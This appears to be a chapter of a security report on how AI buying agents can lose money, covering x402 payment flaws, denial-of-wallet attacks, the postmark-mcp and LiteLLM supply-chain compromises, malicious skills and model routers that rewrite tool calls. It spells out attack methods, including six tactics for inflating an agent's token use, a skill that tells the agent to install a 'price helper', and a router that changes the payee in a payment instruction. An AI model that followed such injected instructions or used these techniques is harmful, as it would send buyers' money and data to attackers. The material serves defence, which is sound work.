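Until August 2026, a dishonest x402 seller could ask for everything in the agent's wallet. The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw* (2026) reports that the standard client software accepted the first payment option the seller offered and had no spending limit. A seller could charge a cent for the first lookup, learn the wallet's address from the payment, check its balance on the blockchain and ask for the full balance next time.

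The flaw affected agents that signed payments automatically and whose developers hadn't added their own limit. The security firm V12 found it by reading the code and running local tests, and neither V12 nor the x402 Foundation, which maintains the software, has reported an attack that used it. New versions released on 18 August 2026 block any payment above $1 by default and accept only stablecoins they recognise.

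Some agents probably still run the old versions. The foundation described the changes as ordinary updates and published no security notice. In October, The Hacker News checked the vulnerability listings that developers rely on and found no warning about the old TypeScript or Python releases.

V12 also found that a malicious server could get an agent to sign a login message meant for a different website. A spending limit doesn't prevent that, because the agent isn't signing a payment.

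A card token with a maximum amount would stop a demand for the clinic's whole balance. Like AP2's constraints, it would allow any inflated price below the maximum.

### A reused authorisation

Copying an exact x402 payment doesn't normally charge the buyer twice, because the token's software on the blockchain accepts each single-use number only once. The seller can still lose money if its web server delivers before the payment settles. Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a live service on a test network. In the most successful round, the service delivered 248 times but collected only one payment. Ling and colleagues found a smaller effect with Coinbase's facilitator. In 3 of 50 rounds, one payment produced two deliveries, and no round produced more.

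Buyers face more risk from "upto" payments, which authorise a maximum that the seller draws on as the agent uses a service. The version Ling and colleagues tested did not give each withdrawal a single-use number, so someone who copied a $1.00 authorisation could use it for up to 99 calls at one cent each, charged to whoever signed it. The attack worked in all 10 trials. Upto payments are still rare, with 39 services in the main directory offering them.

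Card tokens normally come with a one-time code for each payment, so the bank refuses a payment made with a copied token. A token that allows repeated charges, such as one for a subscription, doesn't protect the buyer from further charges by the shop itself, so the clinic should get a single-charge token when it buys toner.

Sellers bear most of the losses in these two studies, partly because of what the researchers chose to test. Li and colleagues assume in their formal model that sellers follow the protocol, and the main attacker in Ling and colleagues' study is a dishonest buyer. A dishonest seller can take the money and send nothing without exploiting a technical flaw.

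### A service that never arrives

A basic x402 exchange doesn't force the seller to deliver. The data service can collect its cent and return an error, and the clinic can only ask for a refund or stop using the service. A one-cent loss wouldn't be worth disputing, but the fake toner shop could keep $1,600 in the same way.

Even an honest seller can fail to deliver if someone else interferes with the payment. Li and colleagues copied a signed payment on its way to a live test service and submitted it to the blockchain first. The payer was charged, but the service's own attempt to settle the payment failed, so the service returned "402 Payment Required" again. The attacker gained nothing, because the signature fixed the payee and the money therefore went to the service. But an agent that treated the second 402 response as a new bill would pay twice, so agents should look up the first payment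 on the blockchain before signing another.

### The 402bridge theft

The first publicly reported theft from a service connected to x402 happened on 27 October 2025, according to ForkLog's *402bridge protocol loses more than 17,000 USDC* (2025). The service, 402bridge, asked users to approve transfers through a web page. Its server then collected their USDC and issued other tokens in return.

The attacker obtained a private key that controlled the service's smart contract, the blockchain program that moved users' money. ForkLog reports that the attacker used the key to take over the contract and withdraw 17,693 USDC from the wallets of more than 200 users. The average loss was less than $90 per user.

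402bridge confirmed that the key had leaked and said it kept the key on a server connected to the internet. It is less clear how the attacker got the key, though the security firm SlowMist suggested an insider might have been responsible. Another firm, GoPlus, pointed to users' excessive approvals, which let the contract take more than their transactions required.

One stolen key could empty so many wallets because of the approvals users had given the contract. If each user had signed an exact payment for a fixed amount, the attacker could not have used the contract to take the rest of their balance. Security experts advised users to revoke their approvals, which would protect any money they still had but not recover what the attacker had taken.

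The attacker exchanged the USDC for 4.2 ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and moved it to another network. Circle can't freeze ether. The reports don't mention any AI agents among the victims. The theft exploited how one service stored its key and used approvals, not a flaw in x402. An agent that had given the service the same kind of standing approval would have lost money in the same way.

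### Metered services and denial of wallet

A supplier can also cost the buyer money without interfering with a payment. Many agents pay for their AI model by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. In what researchers call a denial-of-wallet attack, a malicious tool makes the agent process far more text than its task needs.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied this in September 2026. When an agent calls a tool, its software typically adds the tool's answer to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model at the next step. The buyer therefore pays for the same answer again at every later step. If the conversation starts with P tokens and each answer adds T tokens, N calls to the model process a total of

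N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

input tokens. Suppose the clinic's agent starts with 1,000 tokens, and an honest price tool returns 200 tokens at a time. Three calls process 3,600 tokens. A malicious tool returns 5,000 tokens of plausible padding and keeps suggesting another check. Twenty calls then process 970,000 tokens, and forty process 3.94 million. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the bill.

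Zhang and colleagues tested six kinds of attack:

- returning the same amount of padding each time and asking for another call
- varying the format and size of the padding so that filters don't recognise it
- sending the agent back and forth between several tools
- starting with short answers and making them longer once the task is under way
- asking the model to write long analyses, since output often costs more than input
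- adjusting the length of the answers to stay just below a suspected limit

The researchers ran 243 sessions on models from six families. In the most extreme session, the model processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as in its first call. That multiple greatly exaggerates the increase in cost because it compares a whole session with a single call. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, which is 136 times the $0.025 maximum for a normal session. Of the 69 attack sessions the researchers priced, 51 cost more than $0.10.

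A single loss of $3.40 would hardly matter to the clinic, but a company running 1,000 such sessions a day could lose $3,400. The money goes to the model provider, and the tool's owner profits only if it also charges per call, so the attack is more useful to a competitor or vandal than to a thief.

Deleting old tool answers would reduce costs but can leave the agent unable to finish its tasks. On 12 tasks that needed earlier answers, agents using either of two providers completed only 2 after deletion, compared with 10 and 11 when the answers were compressed. Keeping every answer in full raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%, so compression is a sensible default.

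Zhang and colleagues also propose limits on the size of the prompt, how fast it grows, how often tools can trigger further calls, and total spending. Ordinary software checks these four limits before it sends a tool's answer back to the model. Together, the limits contained all 41 recurring attacks when the researchers replayed the attacks under three settings.

The spending limit works better if it accounts for progress. With a fixed limit of $0.10, agents completed 13 of 24 legitimate tasks, compared with 22 when the software allowed further spending as long as the task was advancing. An attacker might learn to imitate progress, and 24 tasks on one model are too few to show how reliable the rule would be.

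The researchers also scanned 3,830 public code repositories for tool servers and related software and found signs of any such safeguard in only 71. This is weak evidence of how many agents have protection, because the limits belong in the buyer's software, which the scan mostly didn't cover.

Even an honest metered service can be hard to price fairly. Some AI models reason before they answer, and the buyer sees only the answer. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller anywhere from 1 to 9 cents to produce. If the price is 1 cent, the seller may spend nine times what it charges. If the price is 9 cents, the buyer may pay nine times what the answer cost to produce. A price of 3 cents limits both ratios to three. Ling and colleagues prove that no price based only on the visible answer can do better for both sides at once.

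A seller can avoid this problem by charging for the hidden reasoning too, but then the buyer has to trust the seller's count. Ling and colleagues cite an auditing method with a reported detection rate of 94.7%, but a clinic buying a few lookups would do better to set a maximum price for each answer.

### Limits per order, per supplier and per day

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that the spending controls on internet company Cloudflare's new wallet for agents apply to single payments, not to sequences of them. Whoever builds the agent has to add a limit on the total.

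Suppose the data service that charges one cent per lookup turns dishonest and raises its price to $1.00. Every payment still passes, because $1.00 is the most that the x402 software allows by default. If the agent makes one lookup every two seconds, it makes 1,800 payments in an hour and spends $1,800 instead of $18. The clinic meant to spend that same $1,800 on toner.

Now suppose the clinic adds a daily limit of $50. The number of payments that pass is

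daily limit ÷ amount per payment = $50 ÷ $1.00 = 50

The software refuses the 51st payment, 100 seconds after the first. By then the clinic has paid $50 for lookups worth 50 cents, a loss of $49.50. If the clinic also lowers the limit per payment to $0.05, the dishonest service needs 1,000 payments to reach $50, which takes about 33 minutes. The lower limit gives someone more time to notice, but the clinic can still spend $50 in a day.

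A limit per supplier helps when one supplier causes the trouble. If the limit is $5 a day, the data service gets five payments of $1.00 and the agent can still buy from others. An attacker with ten listings under different names could collect the full $50, so the limit should apply to each verified business rather than to each wallet address.

Daily limits also reset every morning, so a $50 limit could let through $1,500 in 30 days if the office manager checks the accounts only at the end of the month. An alert whenever the agent reaches its limit would be cheap and would usually reveal the problem on the first day.

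The clinic needs a separate budget for toner because a $50 limit on everything would block the $1,800 order. Separate budgets also stop a dishonest data service from using up the money for supplies. With any of these limits, the payment system still needs to check the limit and record the payment in one step to prevent double spending.

### Escrow and delayed settlement

For a large order from an unfamiliar seller, escrow is usually better than a spending limit. The clinic pays $1,800 to a third party, which releases the money only when the toner arrives, so a fake shop that ships nothing doesn't get paid.

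ERC-8183, a standard proposed for Ethereum in March 2026, has an evaluator decide whether the seller has delivered. The evaluator could be bribed, as in Virtuals' protocol. A carrier's delivery record is better evidence than the seller's word, but it shows only that a parcel arrived. Ideally, a person at the clinic would open the box before the escrow service releases the money. That would be impractical for a one-cent lookup, where a small deposit and frequent vouchers give similar protection.

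Delayed settlement is simpler. The payment provider holds the money for, say, three days, and either side can raise a problem before the seller is paid. This gives the clinic time to notice a changed account number or an unexpected order, though the toner may not arrive within three days. Honest sellers also wait longer for their money and may charge more to make up for it.

Waiting for a blockchain to confirm a payment protects the seller if the payment later disappears, but it does not give the buyer a right to cancel. Li and colleagues recommend that sellers wait for at least three blocks to confirm a payment below $1 and at least twelve for one above $10.

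### Checking the payee's name

If the clinic pays by bank transfer, its bank may be able to check the payee's name. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the receiving bank reports whether they match, nearly match or don't match. British banks call this Confirmation of Payee, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025.

Checking the payee's name against the account is a good defence against a changed account number. If an attacker replaces the toner shop's account with one in another name, the bank reports the mismatch before the money leaves. The check doesn't help against a fake shop that has opened an account in its own trading name, because the name and account match.

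Banks designed these warnings for people, and an agent might find a reason to ignore one. For example, a dishonest seller could write in its listing that payments go to a parent company with a different name. Ordinary code should therefore stop the payment whenever the bank reports anything but a full match, and a person should ring the supplier on a number the clinic already has.

An x402 payment has no comparable check, because a wallet address has no bank-verified name attached. Payee binding can partly make up for this if the seller publishes its permitted wallets. For card payments, the shop's bank should have checked the business when it opened the merchant account, but the buyer's agent normally can't compare names before paying.

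### What Verifiable Intent can prove

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is a signed record of an agent's purchase. It links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the purchase. Each party sees only the parts it needs, so the shop doesn't have to see the clinic's full instructions to check that the agent is allowed to place the order.

In a dispute, the record could show that the manager authorised up to $2,000 for toner from three named shops. If the agent had spent $2,400 or bought from a fourth shop, the clinic would have good evidence that the agent broke its instructions.

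The record is only as precise as the instructions in it. If the manager wrote "buy toner at a good price", the bank would have trouble deciding whether $98 a cartridge complied. Like AP2's mandates, the record can't show whether a claim in the listing was true. It also can't show whether the box contained toner, so the clinic would still need proof of what arrived.

Verifiable Intent can help prevent a bad payment only if someone checks the purchase against the instructions before the money moves. A bank could then decline the $2,400 order. But if the manager had set a budget but no list of sellers, the bank would have no reason to decline a $1,600 payment to a fake shop for 20 cartridges.

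## Malicious software updates: postmark-mcp and LiteLLM

The spending limits and payee checks that protect a payment are software, and they usually run alongside other software that the buyer got from strangers. A malicious version of any of this software can copy the agent's email or payment keys, even if every shop and payment company is honest.

In September 2025 the publisher of an email tool called postmark-mcp released a malicious update to its users. In March 2026 attackers stole a publishing credential from LiteLLM, a legitimate project, and released malicious versions under its name. Several standard controls help against stolen credentials but do little against a dishonest publisher.

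### One added line in postmark-mcp

Businesses use Postmark to send email. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, maintains an official tool server that lets AI assistants send email through Postmark, and publishes the code on GitHub. On 15 September 2025, a developer using the name "phanpak" uploaded a copy of that code to npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, and called it postmark-mcp. Two days later, The Hacker News reports, the developer released version 1.0.16 with one new line of code, which secretly sent the developer a copy of every email the tool sent.

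The agent had no way to notice the change, because when it used the tool to send an email, the email arrived and the tool reported success. The security firm Koi found the change with an automated scanner and asked the developer about it. He didn't reply, but he deleted the package from npm. That stopped new downloads, but copies already installed kept working. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package.

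Only two days separate the first upload of postmark-mcp from the malicious version. This doesn't fit well with Koi's account of a betrayal of long-standing trust, in which fifteen harmless versions became part of developers' daily work before the malicious sixteenth. The package's developer seems to have relied mostly on Postmark's name, much as the fake Russell & Bromley sites relied on the retailer's. The XZ Utils attacker, by contrast, spent more than two years earning trust before abusing it.

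Koi's damage estimates are also much less certain than the download count, which The Hacker News puts at 1,643 in total. Koi, which calls its own estimate a guess, starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that 20% led to active use, which gives 300 organisations. It then assumes that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, or 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day in total. Downloads can outnumber users because one company's build system can download the same package many times and automated services copy new packages from npm. Some of the 1,643 downloads were also of earlier, harmless versions. If only 2% of weekly downloads led to active use, the same arithmetic gives 30 organisations and 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

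### From a copied email to a stolen payment

Koi lists invoices and password resets among the emails that the tool exposed. Either could lead to payment fraud.

Suppose the toner shop's agent sends invoices through postmark-mcp. The attacker receives a copy of the clinic's $1,800 invoice, with the order number, the due date and the name of the person who handles it. He can then write to the clinic as the shop and ask it to pay into a new account, quoting the real order to make the request much more convincing. If the clinic's agent uses the tool instead, the attacker sees the clinic's outgoing orders and learns which suppliers to impersonate.

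A password reset is more direct. Suppose an online shop sends its reset emails through the tool. The attacker enters a customer's address on the shop's "forgotten password" page, receives the hidden copy of the reset link, sets a new password and orders goods with the customer's saved card. A second login factor, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, would normally stop him.

The tool copied emails, but neither Koi nor Postmark reported that anyone had used them for payment fraud, which remains a plausible next step.

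### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program use more than 100 AI model services through one interface. Companies can also run it as a model router for all their agents. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports more than 95 million downloads a month. Because LiteLLM passes requests to many providers, it often holds the API keys for all of them.

The attackers, a criminal group known as TeamPCP, reached it through Trivy, a free security scanner from the company Aqua. The chain ran roughly as follows:

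1. The attackers stole an access token for Trivy's code repository. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace this to an automated task that ran code proposed by outsiders while giving it access to the repository's secrets.
2. Aqua disclosed a first incident on 1 March 2026 and replaced its credentials, but over several days instead of all at once. In a statement carried by Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua said the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to copy the new ones.
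3. On 19 March the attackers used an Aqua service account to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on a related tool, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.
4. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and packages each new version, installed the newest Trivy whenever it ran a security scan. The malicious scanner copied the credentials it found there, including the one for publishing on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages.
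5. On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 straight to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) name three causes at LiteLLM. Every step of the build shared one environment, the publishing credentials were permanently available in it, and the build was not set to use a specific version of the scanner Trivy. Trivy could therefore read the credentials for releasing the code, although it only needed to read the code itself.

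Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places the theft in GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, but LiteLLM's maintainers, Dholakia and Jaff, say that everything ran on CircleCI, a different service. The maintainers are more likely to be right about their own system, and BoostSecurity also connects CircleCI to the attack.

Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the affected part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so once the package was installed, the malicious code ran even if no program loaded LiteLLM.

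That change also exposed the attack. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that the new file accidentally made copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI research company. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* reports that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion under the public warning on GitHub, and that somebody using the owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned".

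### How long the malicious versions were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, which would mean it ended at about 11:19 UTC. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives a similar time, reporting that PyPI blocked downloads at about 11:25. But Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) reports an exposure of at least two hours, and Integrity360 reports that the block began at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload.

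The longer times fit the other reported events better. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI, and Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48. If both are right, PyPI can't have responded to the report by 11:25. But the 11:48 time comes from a single timeline, so this isn't conclusive.

A company can check its own machines without settling that question. LiteLLM tells users to treat any unpinned installation between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day as possibly affected, and the malicious versions were gone from PyPI by then.

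### What a buying agent would have exposed

According to Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, the March malware's search targets included environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts), configuration files, cloud and database passwords, private key files, and wallets for Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana. Developers commonly keep an agent's payment credentials in these places.

| On the clinic's machine | What a thief could do with it | What would limit the loss |
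|---|---|---|
| Private key of a stablecoin wallet | Send the whole balance anywhere | A small balance, or limits that the wallet provider enforces |
| The agent's signing key and an open AP2 mandate | Sign orders within the manager's limits | A payee list, a low maximum and an early expiry date |
| Access key for a payment provider | Make any payment the key permits | A key restricted to one task |
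| Access keys for AI models | Use models at the clinic's expense | A spending cap at the model provider |
| Database password | Change the account numbers stored for suppliers | A second, protected record of those numbers |

Many of the spending limits described for x402 would not help against a stolen key. Suppose the clinic keeps $1,800 in a wallet, and its own software limits the agent to $50 a day. A thief who has copied the private key doesn't use the clinic's software, so he can take the full $1,800 in one payment. A limit only stops him if somebody other than the key's holder enforces it. A card token restricted to the toner shop is safer, because the bank enforces the restriction.

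Removing the malicious package would not have made the machine safe, because the malware also installed a program that checked about every 50 minutes for more software to download. The clinic would have had to rebuild the machine and replace every credential on it.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Those links don't establish that attackers used each company's credentials, and the published accounts don't describe a theft of money through a buying agent.

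### The October compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It separated the build steps, replaced permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones and began signing its container images, the ready-to-run copies of its software. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish a release. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026.

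*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put the master key for an experimental agent system in a public repository. Colleagues removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the system, where he found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. He used that token to obtain two more from engineers.

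The attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release process and point the process at his own copy of LiteLLM. He then used one token to start the release and another to approve it. The office-laptop rule would have hindered him, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week to ship bug fixes faster. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the rule himself. LiteLLM has since corrected early reports that blamed a recently patched flaw and tokens left in log files.

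The malicious package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. The security firm Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) notes that nobody has established a link to the March attackers.

The October malware was in one respect worse for buyers because it also searched web browsers for saved logins and payment details, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*. An agent that shops through a browser with a saved card would have exposed the card too. The first use of stolen data that Wiz observed came about four and a half hours after the theft, when the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run. Stolen computing may be more attractive to attackers than shopping with someone else's card because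 it is easy to use without a delivery address.

### Skills written in ordinary language

The ClawHavoc campaign placed malicious skills on ClawHub, the public directory for the agent software OpenClaw. These skills raise the same problem with a different kind of component.

A skill is typically a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that the agent loads when a task requires it. A skill for comparing toner prices could contain sensible advice on cartridge sizes and an extra instruction to install a "price helper" from a web address. The skill itself would contain no malicious program for a scanner to find, and the harm would start only when the agent followed that instruction.

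This attack combines a software compromise with prompt injection, so a cautious model might refuse to install the helper. The malicious line of code in postmark-mcp worked with every model because it ran inside the tool.

Malicious instructions in a written skill can also be hard to recognize. For example, a skill might tell the agent to send the supplier list to an outside address for checking. This could be legitimate or a theft, and a reviewer cannot tell which without knowing who owns the address. Reviewers should therefore check what a skill makes the agent download and where it sends information, as well as look for suspicious wording.

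### How the controls would have performed

The table applies the main controls to the three incidents.

| Control | postmark-mcp | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Protects users who had pinned an earlier version | Protects | Protects |
| Delayed updates | Protects only if someone raises the alarm in time | One day is enough | One day is enough |
| Signatures | No protection | Protects if the key is out of the thief's reach and users check | No protection |
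| Provenance | Exposes the imitation if the buyer expects Postmark's repository | Protects if users reject packages without it | Protects only if users check the source repository |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | No protection | Probably protects | No protection |
| Component inventory | Speeds up the response | Speeds up the response | Speeds up the response |
| Isolation and least privilege | Limited protection | Could have prevented the release; limits the buyer's loss | Limits the buyer's loss |

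### Pinning and changes after approval

Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a piece of software, identified by its cryptographic fingerprint. It is the simplest defence against a tool that changes after approval, and there is evidence that it works. In March, users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected by the malicious update because the image used pinned components.

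A version number gives weaker protection than a fingerprint because attackers can change which code it points to. When the attackers redirected 75 of Trivy's version labels, anyone who requested one of those versions by its label got malicious code. A fingerprint check would have detected the change. In Korolevski and Polkovnychenko's account, LiteLLM's first repair specified Trivy version 0.69.3 but did not check the downloaded file's fingerprint. This avoided the malicious 0.69.4 but would not have caught a replaced 0.69.3. Dholakia and Jaff planned to move to fingerprints afterwards.

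Pinning only preserves whatever version the buyer approved. A clinic that installed and pinned postmark-mcp on 16 September would have kept a harmless copy, but one that first did so on 18 September would have kept the malicious version indefinitely. Somebody therefore has to examine the first version, and the clinic would have had a good reason to reject postmark-mcp because its publisher wasn't Postmark.

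Pinning also can't control a tool server that runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier can change the code there at any time without changing anything on the clinic's machine. The clinic can save a fingerprint of the tool's name, description and settings, and require new approval if any of them changes. This would catch a price tool that starts asking for card details. But it would miss a change like the one in postmark-mcp, which could add a recipient without altering the description the agent sees. For tools that handle money or private email, running a pinned copy on the clinic's own machine is safer.

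### Waiting before an update

Even a one-day delay would have kept the malicious LiteLLM versions off the clinic's machine in both March and October, because PyPI had removed them before the delay ended. A seven-day delay would also have helped LiteLLM, because its build system would not have accepted the 19 March release of Trivy until 26 March, two days after the attackers published the malicious packages.

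Security companies now scan new packages automatically, so malware can be discovered even if everyone waits to install updates. Sonatype says its tools blocked the March versions within seconds, and TecnoAndroid reports that several firms spotted the October release within six minutes. A delay gives their warnings time to reach everyone else. Discovery still depended to some extent on early installers in March, when the first public warning came from a victim.

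A delay is less certain to have worked for postmark-mcp. Koi says its scanner caught version 1.0.16 as soon as the hidden recipient appeared, but does not say when it reported this to npm. A buyer who waited three days would have accepted the version on 20 September unless a warning had reached them by then. Small packages attract less attention than LiteLLM, so they probably need a longer wait or a person to compare the old and new versions. That comparison would have been easy for postmark-mcp because only one line had changed.

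Delays also hold back security fixes. A clinic that waited a week for every update would have run the x402 software with no spending limit for an extra week after the August 2026 fix. It needs a way to install urgent fixes sooner without relying only on the publisher's claim that they are urgent, because an attacker can make the same claim about a malicious release. The clinic could reasonably require confirmation from an independent security firm.

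### Signatures and provenance

In March, signatures from LiteLLM could have exposed the malicious packages if the signing key had been out of the thief's reach and users had checked the signatures. A key stored with the publishing credentials would presumably have been stolen too. Signing would not have exposed the malicious version of postmark-mcp, 1.0.16, because its developer could have signed it with the same key as every other version.

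Provenance is more informative. It is verifiable evidence of who built a piece of software, from what source and by what process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for provenance. At its lowest build level, the producer supplies a record of how it built the software. At level 3, a protected build service creates and signs the record, and the build steps cannot access the signing key.

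A provenance record lets a LiteLLM user check, before installing a package, that LiteLLM's build service made it, that the source came from LiteLLM's repository, and that the package's fingerprint matches the one in the record. The March packages would have failed these checks because the attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded them directly to PyPI. The security firm Endor Labs found that the packages contained code absent from the GitHub repository. A thief with a stolen publishing credential can upload a file, but can't use that credential to produce a genuine record that LiteLLM's build service made it. The checks work only if users reject packages that have no record. LiteLLM was adding SLSA provenance only after the attack, so its users could not have run these checks in March.

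Suppose the developer of postmark-mcp had adopted SLSA at level 3. He would have put his code, including the added line, in his own repository. A reputable service would have built version 1.0.16 from it and signed an accurate record naming the developer, his repository and the exact code. The record would have passed every check. Provenance can't reveal a dishonest publisher, because he can include malicious code in the source he publishes without falsifying the record.

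It could still have exposed the imitation. If the clinic wanted Postmark's own tool and checked for Postmark's repository, the developer's record would have named a different one. But this check wouldn't catch a publisher who imitates nobody, such as a developer who offers a useful price-comparison tool under his own name and later adds a line that copies orders.

The October release falls between these cases. LiteLLM's genuine release process built, signed and published the malware, so it would have passed a check for a valid signature. But Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". Software that compared the names exactly would have rejected the image, though a person glancing at the record might well have missed the extra hyphen.

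Even the exact comparison depended on a choice the attacker made. With the owner's token, he could apparently have put the malicious code in the real repository, and the record would then have been correct in every detail, though he would have risked somebody noticing the change. LiteLLM has since moved to "keyless" signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the build process instead of a stored key. This leaves no stored key to steal, but it probably would not have stopped an attacker who controlled the build process.

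### Credentials for publishing

The publishing credential stolen in March worked until someone cancelled it. LiteLLM has replaced it with trusted publishing, in which PyPI gives a particular release process a credential that expires soon after use. A scanner running in a separate step would find no useful credential to copy. A malicious program inside the release step could still use the credential before it expired, so short-lived credentials work best when scanning and release also run in separate steps.

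In October the attacker controlled the process that received a publishing credential, so he didn't need to steal one. He got access through a master key that had been public for months and a GitHub token that could change any repository and switch off its protections. The agent system that held the token needed only to propose code changes. If the token had been limited to that, the attacker could have done much less damage.

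None of this affects a dishonest publisher, who can log in to his own account and publish whenever he likes.

### Knowing which components an agent used

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the packages inside a program and their versions. For an agent, it should also list the models, tool servers and skills. The clinic can use the inventory to check quickly whether it has a problem, though the inventory doesn't stop malware. In March, many people had LiteLLM without having chosen it, because an agent framework or tool server had installed it. A supplier may have a duty to report a breach, but the clinic still has to know whether it ran the affected version.

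The inventory should record publishers as well as names, because "postmark-mcp" alone looks official, while "postmark-mcp, published by phanpak" could lead a reader to ask who phanpak is. Koi, which sells a product that tracks tool servers, says that companies' inventories don't include them at all.

A list of the packages now on a machine can also miss one that was there only briefly. Build systems often install packages in a temporary environment and then delete it, so the search scripts in LiteLLM's March notice check old build logs. Agents that install skills or packages while they work create the same problem. Their software should record each component when it loads and keep the record where the agent can't change it.

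### Keeping payment keys away from other software

For a small clinic, the most useful protection is probably to keep the payment key on a separate machine from the agent, because this doesn't depend on detecting the malware. A small signing program on that machine checks the payee and the limits for each payment the agent proposes before signing it. Malware on the agent's machine could still propose payments, but it couldn't copy the key or exceed the limits.

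The clinic can also restrict which addresses each machine can connect to. The March malware sent stolen data to an address that resembled LiteLLM's but didn't belong to it, and the October malware did much the same. A list of exact permitted addresses would have blocked both. Such a list is too restrictive for an agent that searches the open web for toner, but it works for the signing program, which only needs to reach the payment provider.

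Isolation would have done less against postmark-mcp. The tool needed permission to send email, and it sent the copies through Postmark's genuine service, so the clinic's network traffic would have looked normal and gone to an approved address. A better check would compare the recipients the agent named with those in Postmark's delivery log and flag any extras. The clinic could also give the tool its own sending account, used only for toner orders. A malicious version would then copy the orders but not the patients' letters or the staff's password resets.

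## Model routers that alter an agent's instructions

Many agents reach their model through a router, and whoever runs the router can read and rewrite everything that passes through it. The operator can therefore change an instruction to pay before it reaches the agent, even if every program on the clinic's machine is genuine. This doesn't require malware like that in the compromised LiteLLM releases, because reading the traffic is part of a router's normal job.

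### Why a router can read and change everything

Routers let a company reach many providers' models with one account and one key, switch models when one fails, and send easy requests to cheaper models. Some people use routers because they can't easily buy access directly where they live. OpenRouter, one of the largest routing services, has more than 10 million users and offers over 500 models, according to figures cited in *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

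Encryption normally prevents anyone between an agent and a model provider from reading their messages. A router can read them because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts each message and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection.

Suppose the clinic's agent uses a router while it buys toner. One payment instruction could go wrong as follows:

1. The agent sends the router the manager's request, the shops' offers and a list of tools the model may use, including one that makes payments.
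2. The router decrypts the message and forwards it to the model provider.
3. The model replies with a tool call, a structured instruction to pay $1,800 into the honest shop's account.
4. The router decrypts the reply, replaces the shop's account number with the attacker's and passes the reply on.
5. The agent's software checks that the tool call has the right format and makes the payment.

The model chose the right shop, and the agent followed the instruction it received. The payment receipt goes back to the model through the same router, which could restore the honest shop's account number on it, so the model wouldn't notice the change either. A more careful model wouldn't prevent this attack, because the router sits between the model and the agent.

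Either a payee list on a separate signing machine or payee binding would stop this payment. A changed amount is harder to catch. If the router raised the payment to $1,980, it would still be within the manager's $2,000 limit, although the operator would profit only by splitting the extra money with the shop.

Routers can also buy access from other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) repeats an example from the main study of malicious routers, in which a reseller uses an aggregator that uses OpenRouter. All three can read and change the traffic, but the customer knows only about the reseller.

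### How often routers misbehaved

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., April 2026) reports tests of 428 routers. The tests used coding agents, which write software and run commands, so the results don't include altered purchases. But a router that can change a command can change a payee in the same way.

The researchers sent realistic programming tasks through each router and ran every returned tool call in an isolated environment. They also gave the routers access to monitored credentials for Amazon's cloud service and the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

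| What happened | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Router injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Router injected code only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
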